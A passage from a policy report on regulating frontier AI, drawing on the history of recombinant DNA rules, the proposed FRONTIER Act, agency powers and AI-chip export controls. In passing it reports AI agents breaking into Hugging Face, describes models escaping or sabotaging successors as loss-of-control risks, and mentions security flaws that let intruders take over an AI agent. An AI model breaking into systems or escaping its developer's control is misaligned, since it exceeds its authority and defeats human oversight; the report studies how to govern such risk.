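However, the NIH did not decide to withhold Cline's funding until eighteen months after his experiments. A penalty that slow may deter other scientists, but it can do nothing about an organism that has already spread.

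### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The Guidelines were strict at first, as the Asilomar conference had recommended. The NIH wrote them with almost no data and conceded in 1976 that its confidence rested essentially on the judgment of scientists.

Better evidence came in June 1977, when experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that the NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978, after 18 months of drafts, hearings and public comment. The new version exempted the least hazardous experiments and lowered the containment requirements for most others. It also let anyone propose further changes, and the NIH then amended the rules about every three months.

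The same revision added more outsiders to the committees. The Advisory Committee had started with 14 members, all scientists, and had added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. The revision expanded it to 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The public therefore gained seats as the rules got weaker. This was either a sensible way to keep trust or a late concession, depending on how dangerous one thinks the work was.

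By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Suppose a million clones caused no harm, all were equally risky, and people would have noticed any harm. The chance of harm per clone is then very probably below three in a million, because at that rate a clean record would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. That would not rule out an epidemic, since laboratories went on to make many millions more clones. The findings about K-12 were better evidence because they gave a reason for the clean record.

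Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, count the Guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation, which they credit to the scientists' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. They have a point about the procedure, which allowed research to continue, changed with the evidence and has lasted. More than 2,700 local committees were registered with the NIH in 2022, according to Bloomfield. The agency is only now replacing the Guidelines with a broader policy on biological hazards, which it published in draft in August 2026. The public has until 19 October to respond, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

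Like the 1974 pause, however, the Guidelines were never tested against a real danger. People broke them, and no harm followed because the organisms were harmless. The low hazard seems to explain most of the good outcome. If pBR322 had been as dangerous as the worst fears of 1974, several weeks of unauthorised work at UCSF might have caused serious harm.

The rules for recombinant DNA research could be relaxed partly because the K-12 strain of E. coli was much the same in 1983 as in 1976, so seven years of experience with it still applied. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and a clean record for last year's model is weak evidence that next year's will be safe. Rules for AI would probably have to start moderate and tighten as capabilities grew, which means asking more of companies just as they have more to lose. Biological containment also has no obvious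 counterpart in AI. Biologists could still run their experiments with a bacterium too weak to survive outside the lab, but customers pay for an AI model because it is capable.

### Companies without grants

The original Guidelines did not cover companies that took no federal money. Congress considered extending them in 1977 but did not, so in January 1980 the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance. A company could register its experiments and its biosafety committee, have new bacteria and plasmids certified, and rely on the NIH to protect its trade secrets.

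By 1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered committees. Several had also asked permission to grow cultures larger than 10 litres, the size above which grantees needed approval, to make products such as human insulin and interferon. The NIH reviewed and approved these requests. Some companies had to follow the Guidelines because a few cities and states had made them compulsory for everyone.

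A voluntary register lists only the companies willing to disclose their work, so the NIH had no way of knowing what the others were doing.

### When the government refuses to pay

The NIH paid for gene research and attached terms, but Congress barred federal money for some research on human embryos. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, which Congress added to the NIH's budget law in 1996 and has renewed every year since, covers creating human embryos for research, and research that destroys them or exposes them to more risk than the rules on fetal research allow. Privately funded work remained legal, and in 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with money from the company Geron.

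Congress knew that the research would continue with private money, Cook-Deegan notes, so the amendment should not be judged a failed attempt to stop it. The amendment does keep taxpayers from funding the work. But an agency can attach conditions only to money it is prepared to spend, so refusing to fund the research also gave up a way to control how it was done. A similar gap in funding for research on in vitro fertilisation had begun in 1980, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that it had removed the government's most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

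In October 2014, after safety lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whether or not the government funded them. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The pause directly addressed a catastrophic risk, a possible pandemic, but it had no legal force over privately funded laboratories.

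President Trump's order of May 2025 tried to close that gap. It paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which roughly means experiments that make a pathogen better at infecting or killing. According to Bloomfield, the order explicitly aimed to use the leverage of the NIH's $48 billion budget to govern all pathogen research in the country, including work that scientists pay for themselves. That might well work on universities, since more than 80 per cent of basic biology laboratories in the United States receive NIH money.

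### The equivalent for AI

AI companies do not depend on government money in this way. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report (2026) on their first-quarter results, and two of them later raised their plans. The $725 billion is about 15 times the NIH's annual budget. Not all of it goes to AI, and some of it pays for computing power that the four companies rent to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

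Public money for AI research is tiny by comparison. Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2024 put federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $1.8 billion in 2023. Even if that had since grown tenfold, it would equal only 2.5 per cent of the four companies' planned spending. Safety rules attached to federal research grants would therefore bind university scientists, who can seldom afford to train a frontier model, but not frontier developers.

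The government can also attach terms to what it buys from AI companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion that month. Losing the full $200 million in a single year would have cost Anthropic about 0.3 per cent of that revenue and OpenAI about 0.5 per cent. In 2024 the same sum would have been over 3 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, so the government's leverage as a customer shrinks quickly as the companies grow.

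Direct sales to civilian agencies were worth even less at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. The companies presumably wanted the prestige and the later business, which gives the government somewhat more influence over them than the revenue alone would give it.

The US government already attaches conditions to its spending on AI, though none of the prominent ones concerns loss of control. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Contracts must require a supplier that breaks the terms to pay for removing its system, and the same clause could be used to enforce a safety condition.

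In a dispute early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors from using them too. Anthropic challenged the measures in court, where its finance chief said they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

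That estimate came from a company seeking relief, so it may be too high. It is still many times the value of the contract, because most of the feared loss was business from other customers. Three billion dollars, for instance, would be just under 5 per cent of the annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by July. A government that wants its purchasing rules to hurt a company financially therefore has to apply them to its contractors' purchases as well as its own.

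The dispute is a problem for anyone who hopes to use government purchasing to promote safety, because the government demanded fewer restrictions on a model and the seller defended them. A government can use its purchasing power for whatever aims it has at the time. It also loses that power over a seller when it orders a stop to buying, because it then has no contract left to withhold.

The government might still obtain the cheaper precautions through purchasing. A company would probably admit an inspector or report its accidents to keep a $200 million customer, but it would be much less likely to delay a model. If a delay cost Anthropic 1 per cent of a year's revenue at the July rate, it would lose $650 million, more than three times the most it could earn from the contract. It would be worth copying the NIH's rule for whole institutions, so that a company that sold any model to the government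 had to accept inspection of all its models, including unreleased ones. Otherwise it could sell the government a well-behaved product and keep its riskiest work hidden from inspectors.

Bloomfield thinks the NIH has a good record of writing rules for research but a poor record of enforcing them. Bloomfield would move oversight to a tougher agency when serious errors are hard to spot, when researchers' incentives conflict with the public interest, or when mistakes would have dire consequences. Frontier AI arguably meets all three conditions. A company with $65 billion in revenue can avoid the rules attached to a government contract by turning the contract down, but it would still have to follow rules set by law.

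## National laws and agencies

Congress nearly passed a law on gene research in 1977. When it did not, the federal government fell back on laws written for drugs, pesticides and plant pests, which it still uses to regulate biotechnology.

### The gene-research bills of 1977 and 1978

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Donald Fredrickson of the NIH, concluded that no existing statute clearly covered all recombinant DNA work in companies and universities, and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978.

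Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted an independent national commission of 11 people, most of them not involved in the research, to license and inspect laboratories. His bill let states and cities set stricter rules of their own. Representative Paul Rogers of Florida preferred to give the job to the health department. His bill would have overridden most local rules unless a community could show it needed them.

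Most biologists who took a public position opposed Kennedy's commission. They feared that a statute would fix the rules in place just as evidence about the hazards was arriving, and universities did not want different rules in every city. The American Society for Microbiology organised much of the lobbying. In June 1977, 137 scientists at the annual conference where scientists had first raised the alarm in 1973 signed a letter warning Congress against restrictive legislation.

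The scientists also had new evidence. Participants at the Falmouth meeting had just concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was harmless, and Stanley Cohen reported an experiment in which bacteria joined foreign DNA to their own plasmids without a chemist's help. Opponents of the bills took this to mean that the gene splicing Congress proposed to regulate already happened in nature. Critics replied that Cohen had arranged conditions rarely found in nature, but the argument worked, and Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September.

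A milder House bill in 1978 would have applied the NIH's rules to everyone for two years. Two committees shared responsibility for it, and it never reached a vote of the whole House.

The bills probably changed behaviour anyway, as fear of legislation had done at Asilomar. While Congress was considering them, companies said they would follow the NIH's rules voluntarily, and the NIH gave outsiders more seats on its committees. Threatening legislation takes little effort and can work quickly, but only if people believe the threat. Once the bills had died, the NIH could still ask companies to comply but had no threat to back up the request.

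### How old statutes came to cover biotechnology

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell engineered organisms and release them outdoors, and they needed to know whose approval would hold up in court. In 1984 a federal judge had stopped an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had approved it without properly reviewing the environmental effects.

The White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. It assigned each kind of product to an agency that already regulated similar products. The Food and Drug Administration took drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture took plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and industrial microbes. The framework held that regulators should judge a product by its risks and pay little attention to how it was made.

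The United States regulated genetically engineered organisms under existing laws. This was fast because Congress did not have to vote, and the agencies already had inspectors and legal powers. But the agencies had to fit the new organisms into old definitions. The Environmental Protection Agency had to treat a new microbe as a "chemical substance". The Food and Drug Administration treated the DNA added to a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug, and took about two decades to approve the fish. The Department of Agriculture had authority over an engineered plant mainly when its makers had used DNA from a plant pest, so in 2011 it found that it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant grass whose developer had avoided such DNA. How strictly the government regulated an organism therefore depended partly on the wording of laws written before the technology existed.

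The Trump administration's legislative framework of March 2026 opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and relies on existing regulators and industry standards, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. This approach makes sense for AI in a medical device or a car. It is poorly suited to loss of control, because a dangerous model could escape or sabotage its successors while its developer was still training it, before there was a product for a regulator to examine.

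### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which covers the training of AI models. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive reports and license auditors.

It would apply to any company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The duties would increase with the company's size.

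| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

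This coverage has two gaps. First, a company has to meet both conditions to enter a higher tier, so one that spent billions on research and sold nothing would need neither a safety plan nor an audit. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers could train an equally capable model with a third of the computation each year (an assumed rate), a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 10^25 in two years, and the law might no longer cover its developer at all.

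**Safety plans.** A large developer would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model could contribute by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user (loss of control).

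A developer that changed its plan significantly would have 30 days to publish its reasons. If the bill had been law in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it dropped its pledge to pause. It could still have dropped the pledge, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements had included such a pledge.

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan. For very large developers, a licensed auditor would also judge whether the plan was good enough. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The NIH never had comparable auditors, and it learned of some breaches of its Guidelines from journalists and campaigners.

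But the developer would choose its auditor, and the auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a disaster except in cases of wilful misconduct. The auditor could lose its licence for missing a danger, which gives it some incentive to be careful. The developer would have to tell the auditor within 14 days how it planned to correct a fault. The bill leaves the question of when correction is compulsory to later regulations.

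The auditor would apply an unusual standard, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would cost about $100 quadrillion, so a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction would cancel out $1 trillion of benefits. But nobody can measure so small a probability for an event that has never happened, so the strictness of the standard would depend on what the auditor assumed. An auditor who assumed a one-in-ten-million chance would approve a model with the same $1 trillion of benefits.

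Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, though the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company's lawyers might dispute whether the term applies. Every three months, large developers would also normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This would partly fill the gap that Chan and colleagues found in existing reporting laws.

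Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A full year of penalties at that rate would come to about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, so a company determined to break the rules could afford to pay them. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which would be harder to ignore.

**Emergency orders.** Section 8 contains the bill's strongest power. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. An auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. The process would run as follows:

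- The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company first if the danger is too close. It lasts at most 45 days.
- The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
- A final order requires written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
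- The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The prison term probably matters more, because executives would serve it themselves, whereas shareholders could bear the cost of a fine. The order would also cover models derived from the suspended one, but it could do little about people who had already downloaded the model's weights.

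The bill's provisions would take effect at different times. Safety plans would be due a year after it became law. The stricter assessments would start up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first auditor able to do them, and the licensing rules could take six months to write. Section 8, which would let the Secretary stop a model, has no such delay, so at first the Secretary would have few of the reports needed to decide when to use that power.

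Section 9(b) would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the provision. States would keep their powers over child safety, their own purchasing and how people use AI.

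### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the same two sponsors released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe its main terms.

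| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion spent, over three years |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws about how models are built | Bar in three areas, with no end date |
| Federal rules for frontier models | Expire after three years | No expiry |
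| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The narrower treatment of state law won over at least one opponent. The consumer group Public Knowledge had rejected the June draft but supported the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The July bill was not narrower in every respect, however, because it made the bar on state rules permanent.

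Dropping the whistleblower section looks like a mistake, because outsiders may first learn of a dangerous experiment from a worried researcher like Coxon. The June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employer could still sack an employee for doing so, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers also have no way to report a breach of the law itself.

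On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill. The rewrite changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, meaning federal law would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also switches from Rogers's approach to local rules, which the July bill had followed, to Kennedy's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. For example, a state might require faster reports from fewer companies.

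The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) take these details from Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Compared with the July text, the new rules would more directly address the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. Their effect would depend on what companies must measure, and Trahan had not released the full wording by the end of November.

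Obernolte had not agreed to the changes either, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The original bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Committees, votes and the veto

Several committees in Congress share responsibility for AI. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Science, Space and Technology Committee, much as the 1978 gene-research bill had needed two committees. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan had a leadership post on Energy and Commerce when they released their draft, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Trahan's party was also divided. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the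 June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

A select committee could consolidate work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

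In November, House members formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The co-chairs plan to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group after an AI incident, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. That could save time, since many legislators know little about the technology. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so it depends on the committees whose rivalries are part of the problem.

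The midterm elections made it easier to get the votes to pass a law, giving Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, leaving Democrats at most 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

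Whether President Trump would veto the bill is uncertain. His administration helped stop a similar Utah bill, which also used the 10^26 threshold and required public safety plans. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the Utah bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is indirect evidence about a federal bill, because the White House may object to state rules more than to safety plans. But Trahan's rewrite would create a new regulator and leave strict state laws in place, and the administration's framework opposes both.

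A bill without the votes to override a veto may still be useful. Kennedy's bill never became law, but scientists were more careful while they thought it might. AI companies that expect a different president in 2029 have a reason to adopt audits now, while they can influence what the law will treat as normal practice. This works only if no disaster happens first, and it does little to restrain a company that thinks it can win the race before then.

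### What agencies can do without a new law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main technical body for testing AI. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement with the companies.

The center's testing can be useful. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the center's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had good reason to cooperate, because the repair was cheap and protected its customers. The arrangement would face a much harder test if the center found a model too dangerous to release, and the center has no power to make a company act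 on such a finding.

The June draft would have written the center into law and given it $100 million a year for three years, but kept its guidelines voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the center to track how much AI systems are helping to build their successors. This tracking would help the government recognize when to be concerned. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the proposal as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

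The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal power over AI companies, but that power is meant for policing business practices rather than existential risk. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents, and a 1914 law lets it act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company published a safety policy and secretly broke it, the FTC could treat that as deceiving its customers.

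This gives the FTC more power over companies that make more safety promises. A developer that published no safety policy would have no such promise to break, and Anthropic reduced its exposure to FTC action when it dropped its pledge to pause. The FRONTIER Act would remove the advantage of promising less by making safety plans compulsory.

The FTC has also forced companies to destroy AI models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had allegedly misled its users, agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from their pictures. So a federal agency can have a trained model deleted, at least when the company has wronged consumers and the model has not already escaped the company's control.

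The Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, is closer to existential risk than the FTC, at least in name. Clayton has relevant experience as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces disclosure rules against public companies. As director of national intelligence, he can also bring together what the spy agencies know about foreign developers. But a president cannot give a new office legal powers that Congress has not granted. The force can coordinate agencies and put pressure on the companies that signed the White House Accord, but its orders to companies are binding only if they have a basis in existing law.

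### Whether any federal body could halt training today

Suppose officials learned that an American company was training a model likely to escape its control, and the company refused to stop. No federal statute clearly lets them order it to. They would have to try laws made for other purposes, as biotechnology regulators did in 1986:

- The FTC could ask a court for an injunction against an unfair practice. It would have to show a likely and substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. A judge could act within days, but on an untested theory about a model that nobody had yet bought.
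- The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets a president demand information from industry and put government orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could perhaps order so much computing time that none remained for training, but that would stretch a law meant to increase production.
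- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions that involve foreign interests. The threat must come largely from abroad, which makes it a poor fit for an American company training a model at home.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. No court has decided whether that includes a data centre full of AI chips.
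- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally break into computers. Prosecutors could use it after an escape, if they could prove that someone at the company had intended the break-in.

A telephone call from the president might work faster than any of these, because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill for permits, contracts and chip exports. However, the president would have to be willing to intervene.

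Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation by giving the Secretary of Commerce a defined power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. The Secretary would have to give reasons and defend them in court, which partly addresses Chan and colleagues' worry that governments might slow every company except a favourite. But the president can dismiss the Secretary, and the courts could review only an order to restrict a model, not a decision to let training continue.

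## Control of AI chips and computing power

Officials have to find a dangerous training run before they can stop it. Code and model weights are easy to hide, but the chips that train a frontier model fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

### Why chips are easier to find than bacteria

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in 90 days using 10^26 operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 22 megawatts, about as much as 18,000 American homes. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $1 billion.

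Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a handful of rivals design them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over any of these companies can restrict the supply to many developers at once.

To do recombinant DNA research in 1976, a biologist needed a strain of *E. coli*, plasmids that colleagues would send on request, some enzymes, and equipment that many university departments already owned. No government could have controlled the research by controlling these supplies, so the NIH had to rely on scientists' own reports.

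Governments are starting to collect some relevant information about computing. A permitting bill that Congress sent to President Trump in December 2026 would make data centres report their energy use to a federal agency, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports. But regulators cannot tell from a site's energy use whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

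Chip controls are also much weaker once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A government would have little hope of finding eight chips, though it might notice 32,000.

### Licences, thresholds and location checks

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods. For AI chips, the department relies heavily on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

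The US Commerce Department can change its export rules quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual public notice and comment. But the rules require licences only for chips going abroad, so an American developer can buy as many as it can afford for use at home.

Governments can require domestic developers to report training runs that exceed a set number of operations. A developer can estimate a run's operations in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. An inspector could roughly check this estimate against the developer's hardware, since 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

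Location checks could help the government find chips that are exported legally and then moved somewhere else. In one method, a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip responds with a code that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the response within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. The check would not reveal who was renting the chip or what they were doing with it, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

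### How a threshold loses its reach

Any fixed threshold, including the FRONTIER Act's, covers less as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year and a model needs 10^26 operations now, an equally capable model will need 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

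| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 320 |

Faster chips would further reduce the figures in the last column. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a threshold based on training compute does not include this extra computation.

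The computing threshold would still cover the newest models if the leading companies kept using more computation, but it would miss smaller developers that could reproduce today's most advanced models two years later using less computation. How much this matters depends on whether models that are dangerous today will still be dangerous in two years, or whether the danger always comes from the most advanced system. Regulators could keep these reproductions covered by lowering the threshold each year, but they would then have to inspect more and more developers.

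### H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a 25 per cent fee. The Biden administration had banned sales of advanced AI chips to China. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports Trump's argument that the sales would help American chipmakers stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

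The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, used to presume that it would refuse such licences. It now considers applications case by case for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. AMD's competing MI325X, at about 20,900, falls just under the TPP limit.

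An exporter must show that a sale to China will not delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. None of the conditions concerns whether the buyer can control the models it trains.

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. More than 30 per cent were for companies that the Pentagon now links to China's military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds that only one of the four named companies, Tencent, was on the Pentagon's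 list when the department approved its licence. It also reports that Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, so the department refused some very large requests.

Few of the approved chips had reached China by July, when a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before stopping shipments. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. A single company with all of them could have carried out 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

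Commerce had the licensing information all along, but the public learned the details only because the committee's chair used a power in the 2018 law to release them. Arora notes in *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* that such a release is unusual.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm. It spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 67,000 chips, twice as many as the 90-day training run would need.

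US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* cautions that nobody has established the allegation. The case moved slowly:

- 2024: US authorities begin investigating.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.
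- Late 2025: The case passes to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contact Commerce investigators. Lau and colleagues attribute this account to the New York Times, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure.
- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology.

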